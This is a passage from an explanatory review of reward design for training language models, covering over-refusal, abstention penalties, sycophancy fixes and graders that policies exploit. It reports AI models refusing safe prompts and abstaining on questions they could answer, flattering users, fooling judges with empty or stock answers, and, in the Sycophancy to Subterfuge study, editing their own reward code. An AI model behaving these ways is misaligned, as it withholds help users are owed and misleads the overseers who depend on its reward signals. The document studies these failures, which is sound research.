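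Training then penalises a needless refusal whenever one appears in a rollout. Human evaluators compared three of the resulting policies:

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With corrected human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards removed most of the over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. XSTest would have shown little of the drop in over-refusal, because the policy trained on human labels refused only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts the researchers used, compared with 15.6% of OpenAI's own safe prompts.

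The method depends on the grader's accuracy. The largest grader classified 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe prompts. Hand-chosen weights also led to more over-refusal than fitted ones. The rules reward a fixed form of refusal, so a stock reply to a harmful request is intended behavior.

### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

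Training a model to either comply or refuse makes the decision depend heavily on how a request sounds. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used instead for GPT-5. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

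reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply that seriously violates the safety policy gets a safety score of 0, which makes the reward 0. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it also earns little. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

This removes most of the reward for a bare refusal, but it encourages vague partial answers. Suppose a partial answer reliably scores *h* for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness but has a probability *p* of scoring 0 for safety. The full answer's average reward is 1 − *p*, which is higher than the partial answer's only if *p* is below 1 − *h*. If the grader gives partial answers 0.6 for helpfulness, that limit is 40%. If it gives them 0.9, the limit is 10%, the same as under a penalty of 9. Training with a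 generous grader would therefore lead the policy to hold back detail on many prompts that are probably harmless.

The published results show no sign of this on average, though some prompts could still get vague answers. OpenAI compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained with the older refusal training or with safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and its safe replies to harmless requests were slightly more helpful. On malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, but much of that is because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and safety advice 2. The new model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

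Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared replies to 2,000 prompts related to wrongdoing. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and rated the two similarly for safety. These judgments are stronger evidence than the automated scores because the reviewers applied their own standards. Refusal rates don't capture vague answers, so developers who want to track them need to count them separately, as *RefusalBench* does with partial compliance.

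### Guessing and saying "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing at factual questions because most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. When the researchers asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its rubric may still favour an answer with invented details.

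Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. For a model to answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty should be

*c* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is the threshold formula rearranged, with *t* as the lowest acceptable chance of being right. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and 90% requires 9. (For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues proposed this for tests, where it works if the model chooses the best response to the rule. Several groups have also used it as a training reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and they varied the reward for "I don't know":

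| Reward for "I don't know" | Accuracy above which answering pays | Granite (2 billion parameters) abstained | Qwen (4 billion) abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped once the required accuracy exceeded its average. Qwen, whose average was above the highest requirement, learned to abstain more selectively. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%.

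The result also depends on whether the model has already learned to abstain. When Granite was first trained by imitation to abstain on questions it got wrong, a reward of 0 for abstaining led to 7% abstention, compared with 78% without this training. On open-ended maths, Granite without imitation training almost never wrote "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce and abstention stayed at zero. With imitation training, abstention on maths rose from 5% at a reward of −0.95 to 96% at 0. The tests used only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

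Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the penalty for wrong answers instead. Their model started with 70% accuracy on school maths, so the formula gives a critical penalty of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy above which answering pays | Abstentions after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
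| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% in both runs |

The model kept answering at a penalty of 2.9 because its accuracy on the problems it answered rose past 75% within 40 steps. At 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but had reached only about 80% when it stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race to become accurate enough before the policy stops attempting problems. Under the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

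### How abstention spreads to easy questions

Penalties for wrong answers to hard questions can make a network less likely to answer easy ones, because the same weights affect its answers to every question. A policy that followed the formula on each question separately would abstain only on the hard ones.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained it on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose reward on average, and tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 100% to less than 1%. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering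 the easy ones.

Answering the easy questions would have earned more reward than abstaining, with or without the penalty, so abstaining on them was not an exploit. The policy learned to answer nothing, which earns more than answering everything but less than choosing which questions to answer.

The model then has difficulty recovering, because the reward has almost no effect once answers are rare. If the model answers with probability *s*, a small change in its log-odds of answering changes *s* in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when *s* is 50% but only about 0.001 when *s* is 0.1%. The KL penalty doesn't help, because its effect shrinks by the same factor. The penalty is also small, even when the model refuses every question. If the reference policy answers 88% of questions, the KL divergence is then log(1 ÷ 0.12), or about 2.1, so the penalty is about 0.02 at a β of 0.01.

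Average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so the training curve looks like an improvement. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps before recovering on most of the easy questions. Both models came from the same family. The first word of each output had to be either an answer marker or a refusal, so free-form refusals may behave differently.

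GRPO can cancel the effect of this penalty's size, as it can with a length penalty. In a group of 16 rollouts with 15 abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is about −3.9 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A single right answer among 15 abstentions gets +3.9. Once answers are rare, a penalty of 9 works like a penalty of 1, and training encourages the policy to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Designers who set the penalty at 9 to require 90% confidence would get more wrong answers than they planned for.

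Training does not always collapse into constant abstention. In *TruthRL* (2025), which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, abstention rose on one set of questions and fell on another. But *KARL* (2026) found that the same rewards often led models to abstain on everything. Early in training, many groups of rollouts contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so the policy learned to abstain before it had found right answers. When every rollout in a group abstains, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. Che and colleagues suggest that successful runs used question sets on which answering every question did not lose reward.

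### Repairs for over-abstention

The simplest repair is to penalise needless abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this with a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable ones, abstaining earns 0.3, plus another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. This discourages blanket abstention but rewards guessing on answerable questions that the model can't solve. A model that has no idea of the answer and can't explain what is missing scores better on average by guessing, unless it is more than 77% sure that the question is unanswerable.

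*TIAR* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining on each question according to how many of the policy's attempts succeed. The reward is 1 if all attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. Answering and abstaining still break even at a 50% success rate, but abstaining on the easiest questions is now penalized as much as a wrong answer.

The reward for good answers can also be set too high. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether programs contained bugs. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward without a check, while "buggy" earned a reward only with an input that exposed the bug. When an average attempt to expose a bug initially earned twice as much as the verdict "correct", the models still recognised 79% and 78% of the correct programs. When it earned three times as much, these shares fell to 45% and 52%, because the models called too many programs buggy.

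Changing when rewards are introduced can also help. On logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers with valid proofs and later added a reward for an unproved verdict. In three runs, the model gave the honest verdict in at least 67% of cases. When they used the later reward from the start, that share fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. A developer could presumably apply this to abstention by starting with a small penalty for wrong answers and raising it as accuracy improves.

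Che and colleagues take abstention out of training altogether. Their model must answer every question, and training also teaches it to report its confidence. Developers then set a threshold in the finished product, which shows "I don't know" if the confidence is too low. The confidence part of the reward is

1 − (*Y* − confidence)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this is highest when the reported confidence equals the chance of being right. On its own, however, it would create a new exploit. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% scores 0.76 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores a perfect 1. The researchers foresaw this and added a reward of 2 for a right answer. Honest work then earns 1.56 and the deliberate mistake still only 1.

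With this reward, the smaller model answered around 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The experiments used a simple classifier to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so they did not test whether a model would learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

### Chosen thresholds and accidental ones

Some over-refusal is reasonable for the sake of safety. If 30% of answers would be bad, refusing 1,000 prompts withholds 700 good answers and prevents 300 bad ones. This is clearly worthwhile if each bad answer does nine times as much harm as a good one does good. Mu and colleagues' summary score weights safety and willingness to answer equally, and the policy with no safety data scores higher (95.8) than the one with human safety labels (91.7). A developer who gives more weight to preventing harm could reasonably prefer the second.

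This defence applies only to refusals that the chosen penalty explains. With a penalty of 9, a policy should still answer prompts with a 2% risk. No plausible weighing of harms would justify OpenAI's first policy, which refused every safe prompt, or Che and colleagues' model, which stopped answering questions that it got right about 95% of the time.

Developers can check whether a penalty has caused needless refusals by writing down, before training, how high the risk of a bad answer should be before refusing scores higher than answering. This threshold should account for any credit given to null responses. After training, they can force the policy to answer a sample of the prompts it refuses, in a secure setting, and measure how many answers are bad. If the risk is mostly above the threshold, the refusals follow from the penalty the developers chose, and anyone who objects to them should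 dispute the penalty. If many refused prompts carry little risk, the developers should look for a grader that flags harmless answers, credit for needless refusals, or caution that has spread from harder prompts.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, since a medical service and a quiz game need different ones. Training with one fixed penalty gives a model a single attitude to risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train on stated thresholds did not make models behave differently at different thresholds, but that the paper's own method does. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports success, on hard maths problems. At a threshold of zero, its models answered every question and were about as accurate as a model trained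 only for correctness. Their wrong answers fell quickly as the threshold rose.

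## Corrections for sycophancy

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model praises weak work, endorses mistaken beliefs or drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects. A correction for sycophancy can teach a model to contradict users who are right, just as a penalty for harmful answers can lead to over-refusal.

### How preference data rewards agreement

People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model on their preferences can make it sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A language model labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed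 a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

Agreement is often correct, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and most other comparisons were ties. The gap was smaller in two other datasets and often largest where the user was right. However, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points.

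Reward models sometimes favor sycophantic replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

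Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three sycophancy benchmarks to test three open models after each stage of training. When the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons. A developer who corrects only the reward may therefore leave most of the sycophancy in place.

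### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

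OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the existing reward scores an honest correction 0.3 points higher than flattery, and each of three new signals scores flattery 0.12 points higher than the correction. Adding any one of the signals leaves the correction 0.18 points ahead, but adding all three puts flattery ahead by 0.06.

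Before release, the combined model also did generally well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it probably shared the bias of the new reward. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

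On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the previous version. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said behavioural problems could block a launch. It also planned an optional early trial for users and promised to give hands-on testing more weight.

OpenAI added the ratings to make better use of feedback, not to fix sycophancy, but they disrupted a safeguard that had been working. The bonus that sent the bicycle in circles also rewarded unwanted behaviour without being a fix for an earlier problem.

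### Why a test needs users who are right

Many sycophancy tests include only users who are wrong. In a common version, the model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the tester counts how often the model gives in. A model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score. In tests where the user states a wrong belief at the start, a model that contradicts everyone also gets a perfect score.

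Suppose a test has 100 users who are wrong and 100 who are right:

| Policy | Wrong users corrected | Right users confirmed | Score on wrong users only | Score on all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 40 | 95 | 40% | 67.5% |
| After a crude fix | 80 | 50 | 80% | 65% |
| After a selective fix | 80 | 90 | 80% | 85% |
| Always disagrees | 100 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The one-sided score can't distinguish the crude fix from the selective one. The crude fix's effect also depends on how many users are right. If four in five are, it lowers the share of good replies from 84% to 56%.

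A reward built on the one-sided test has the same flaw. A policy that always disagrees earns the full reward, more than one that checks each claim and sometimes makes a mistake. Without the correction, contradicting a user who is right would earn less than confirming the answer, so by the removal test, the correction created this exploit. Including users who are right in the training data removes the incentive, because always disagreeing then fails on all of them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) balances its training data this way to keep the model from collapsing into "always disagree".

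Training data can also be one-sided in the other direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses maths examples in which the user always supplies the correct answer and the model confirms it. Models trained on these examples learn to confirm wrong answers too. The paper's test has three parts, in which the user suggests a right answer, a wrong answer or none. The part with no suggestion helps to separate sycophancy from ignorance, since a model may accept a wrong answer only because it can't solve the problem by itself.

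### Training models not to give in

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, measured both kinds of error after training. They tested whether models with about 7 billion parameters still answered correctly when the user suggested a wrong answer. They then took 1,000 questions that the models had got wrong and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. The results for two of the models were:

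| Method | Mistral: correct despite a wrong suggestion | Mistral: accepts a right suggestion | Qwen: correct despite a wrong suggestion | Qwen: accepts a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Imitating examples of disagreement | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART, the authors' method | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

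Imitation made the models somewhat harder to mislead, but they accepted far fewer correct suggestions than models that had only been given a step-by-step prompt. The comparison is rough because Beigi and colleagues do not report how often the original models accepted correct suggestions without that prompt.

SMART also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards each step of reasoning that makes the model more certain of the correct answer. The user is wrong in both situations that Beigi and colleagues set out to correct, so always rejecting the user's suggestion would have been safe. SMART's results suggest that correcting only cases where the user is wrong need not teach a model to always disagree, if the reward also favours working out the answer.

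Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested the trade-off more directly, with four models and four question sets. They measured caving, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user suggests another without evidence. They also measured updating, where a model corrects a wrong answer after reading a reference note, presented either neutrally or as the user's own claim. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

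When the training pairs only taught models to withstand pressure, caving fell in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, at least one of the two measures of updating fell too, though sometimes by only a point or two. The largest loss came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a fact-checking set:

| Training pairs | Change in caving | Change in updating, neutral note | Change in updating, user's claim |
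|---|---|---|---|
| Withstand pressure | −32.9 points | −53.7 points | −48.9 points |
| Withstand pressure and accept evidence | −26.4 points | +0.9 points | +9.7 points |

Adding training examples of accepting evidence kept most of the benefit here and removed the harm. But this joint training reduced caving and improved at least one measure of updating in only 10 of the 16 combinations. The Qwen model rarely caved before training, and training it to withstand pressure made it cave more often on all four question sets. This increase can't be an exploit, because nothing in the training rewarded caving.

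Part of the difficulty is that many of the same neurons affect both behaviours. Ma and colleagues listed the 50 neurons that most influenced each behaviour on one question set, and between 32 and 45 were on both lists. Training that weakens one response to the user is therefore likely to weaken the other, much as training models to abstain on hard questions can stop them answering easy ones.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports a similar result for prompting and steering. Telling models not to be sycophantic, or steering them by altering their internal activity, made them less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and more credible sources. The paper also found that Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus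 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most good advice. This comparison doesn't show whether training against sycophancy caused Opus 5 to ignore good advice, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

### Hedging and coldness

A model can also avoid agreeing with a wrong user by refusing to commit to an answer. The clearest figures come from a prompting study, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), which added an instruction against sycophancy to questions in which the user stated a false belief. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek switched to an uncertain answer in 21.8% of the cases it had previously got right, and Doubao in 20.9%. The instruction also made models less likely to adopt the user's mistake, but by at most 6.5 percentage points. A test that counted only agreement with false beliefs would have missed the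 hedging.

The evidence that sycophancy fixes make models cold is mostly user complaints. In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI says it scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. It reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. But many users found GPT-5 cold and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. It also made GPT-5.1, released that November, warmer by default.

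The complaints about GPT-5's coldness are consistent with over-correction, but they could also stem from its many other differences from GPT-4o or from some users' attachment to the older model. If OpenAI's tests were sound, the coldness was a side effect that OpenAI could reverse without bringing the sycophancy back. A test built from prompts that provoke sycophancy would not show whether the model had also started to contradict users who were right.

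Training experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether warmth itself causes sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models became more likely to endorse false beliefs, particularly when users said they were sad.

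*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the warm training on a larger set of conversations and added a control group trained on the original wording. On a benchmark of opinions, Qwen's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 6.4% to 4.4% after warm training and to 4.1% after training on the unchanged conversations. A DeepSeek model also did worse with the unchanged conversations than with the warm ones, while a Llama model did slightly better. Much of the damage may therefore come from retraining a finished model on unsuitable data.

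Making a model colder also seems to reduce sycophancy only slightly. An earlier version of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), compares a Llama model with a cold version of it. A user's stated belief lowered the original model's score by an average of 7.4 points across nine kinds of prompt, and the cold model's by 6.5. The cold model scored higher overall.

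### Penalising agreement only with false beliefs

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose a correction that avoids rewarding needless disagreement:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement, only if the user's belief is false

Here agreement is 1 or 0 and λ is the size of the penalty. To see why the condition matters, suppose that agreeing scores 1 point more than disagreeing, whoever is right, and that the weight of the KL penalty is 1. Before training, the policy agrees with 20% of wrong users and 90% of right ones. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives:

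| Penalty for agreement | Agrees with wrong users | Agrees with right users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 96% |
| 1, false beliefs only | 20% | 96% |
| 3, false beliefs only | 3% | 96% |
| 3, all beliefs | 3% | 55% |

A penalty of 1 exactly cancels the extra reward for agreeing, so training leaves sycophancy unchanged. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the penalty that does this while otherwise changing the trained policy as little as possible. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is present before preference training, developers would need a larger penalty to remove it.

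The proposal has not been fully tested in training. It requires developers to know which beliefs are false and to have a program that detects agreement. Such a detector will make mistakes, because a reply can support a belief through its choice of facts without endorsing it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia warn that training could exploit these mistakes. A policy that learned to agree by implication would still be sycophantic, so the original exploit would survive the correction.

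Developers could instead change the instructions given to an AI grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using graders that either emphasised each value or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average when the grader emphasised the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. With a neutral grader, the figure was 37.9%.

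Reversing the criteria reduced sycophancy by only about one percentage point compared with neutral grading, even though the researchers had picked values likely to show an effect. The test questions contained false, disputed and unverifiable claims but no category of valid ones, so the test couldn't show whether the reversed criteria also taught the model to reject true claims.

### Sycophancy and reward tampering

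Correcting sycophancy might also prevent more serious reward hacking. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's politics, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. When given access to the code that calculated their reward, models trained on the whole series edited their reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 attempts.

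Training the models not to exploit the early tasks reduced this tampering but did not eliminate it. The tampering had never earned a reward during the earlier training, so the models had generalized from the hacks that did. Removing the reward for sycophancy before it shapes the model may therefore work better than training the sycophancy away afterwards. However, Denison and colleagues designed their tasks to encourage cheating, and ordinary training may produce much less of it.

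## Replacement graders and their own weaknesses

Developers can replace or supplement a flawed grader instead of adding penalties to its scores. They might use a language model instead of fixed rules to check answers, average the scores of several reward models, score each step of the reasoning, or have a judge follow a checklist. These methods fix real faults, but they also introduce different grading mistakes that the policy can exploit.

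### Letting a language model check answers

A verifier that follows hand-written rules may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such verifiers on maths answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (first titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*). More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They made this mistake more often with stronger policies, which solve harder problems that have more complicated answers.

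A language model can recognise that two differently written answers are equivalent. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier, which applies the rules first and uses a small language model to check only the answers that the rules reject. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks with the hybrid and 55.0% with rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check by rule.

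The researchers then tried to improve the hybrid by fine-tuning its language model to grade answers. The model now accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward rose sharply while its answers got much worse according to GPT-4o, an independent judge. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or long gibberish, which the fine-tuned model often accepted.

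A grader can judge ordinary answers well and still reward nonsense. If a meaningless answer passes 30% of the time, it earns more on average than an honest attempt at any problem the policy solves less often than that. The verifier accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of tests before fine-tuning and 29.5% afterwards, but the policy trained against the original version did not exploit this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the exploit, so the same verifier might fail with a stronger policy.

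Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, saw a similar collapse with a much larger grader, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that introduced a solution without giving one. They then tested ten responses with no content, either punctuation or opening phrases, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the graders accepted them.

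| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a specialised verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, the retrained verifier, 7 billion | 0.1% | 2.9% |

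Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on the 160,000 graded answers behind Multi-sub RM, plus 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong. The added sentences included none of the ten test responses, so the verifier had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. Its grades also matched those of human graders about as well as before. Most of the protection came from the original 160,000 examples, though, since Multi-sub RM and Master-RM started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

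These tests used fixed responses, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier did better on fixed answers and then failed in training. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Huang and colleagues used different prompts and problems, and the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the prompt cut this model's false-positive rate on school maths from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a grader often needs to see the question, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised its average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

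A discriminative verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, seems to be safer. Huang and colleagues think this leaves less text for an odd answer to influence. They trained a policy against a discriminative verifier with 3 billion parameters, and the verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This is better evidence than a test on fixed responses, although it comes from one policy and one set of maths problems.

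### Averaging several reward models

A single reward model may overrate some answers by accident. If other reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores reduces the effect of each one. Suppose five models score four answers:

| Answer | True value | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fools one model | 4 | 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 4 |
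| Badly fools one model | 4 | 19, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Fools every model | 4 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |

Averaging the scores of five reward models protects against ordinary mistakes, but a large enough error by one model can still outweigh four sound scores. Adding models to an average can therefore add exploits, if a new model makes an enormous mistake that the original reward model did not. Using the lowest score prevents this, but a good answer then gets a low score if even one model underrates it.

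Combining reward models in an ensemble does not help when every member makes the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members had similar patterns of error. Ensembles worked better when the members differed in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to continue text, than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models reduce hacking, but points out that real members often come from the same base model and so tend to share mistakes. Separate pretraining also does not correct faults in the preference data. If the raters favoured long answers, every member can learn to favour them.

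A newer test reached the same result in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy that learned maths using its own judgments of its solutions as the reward. Accuracy on school maths rose at first, then declined while the reward kept increasing. The same thing happened when an ensemble of models judged the solutions instead, although the reward was smoother. The policy had apparently found answers that every model in the ensemble scored highly.

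*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows why looking for disagreement between the models fails to catch errors they all share. In the table, disagreement would reveal the two answers that fool only one model, but not the answer that fools all five, because the models agree on it.

Ensembles are also expensive because developers have to train and run several large models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) propose a single reward model that builds its score from a small number of factors and estimates its uncertainty about them. The restriction is meant to keep superficial features such as length from affecting the score. They report that the method reduces over-optimisation. However, the model still learns from the same human preferences, so it could keep a preference that is consistent across the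 data.

### Scoring each step

A verifier that checks only the final answer does not show which step of a long solution went wrong. A process reward model scores every step, which gives the policy more to learn from. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on human judgements of individual steps in maths solutions. Policies that learned from it needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of a policy trained on final answers.

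Reinforcement learning normally adds up all the rewards in a rollout, so every extra step with a positive score increases the total. Suppose a process reward model scores steps from 0 to 1, and a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The policy could add six restatements of earlier steps, each scoring 0.95. It could instead write six remarks about how it plans to solve the problem, also scoring 0.95 each, and stop without solving it.

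| How the scores are combined | Correct solution | Solution with six restatements | Six plans and no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Clipping: subtract 0.9 from each score, cap at 0, then add | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
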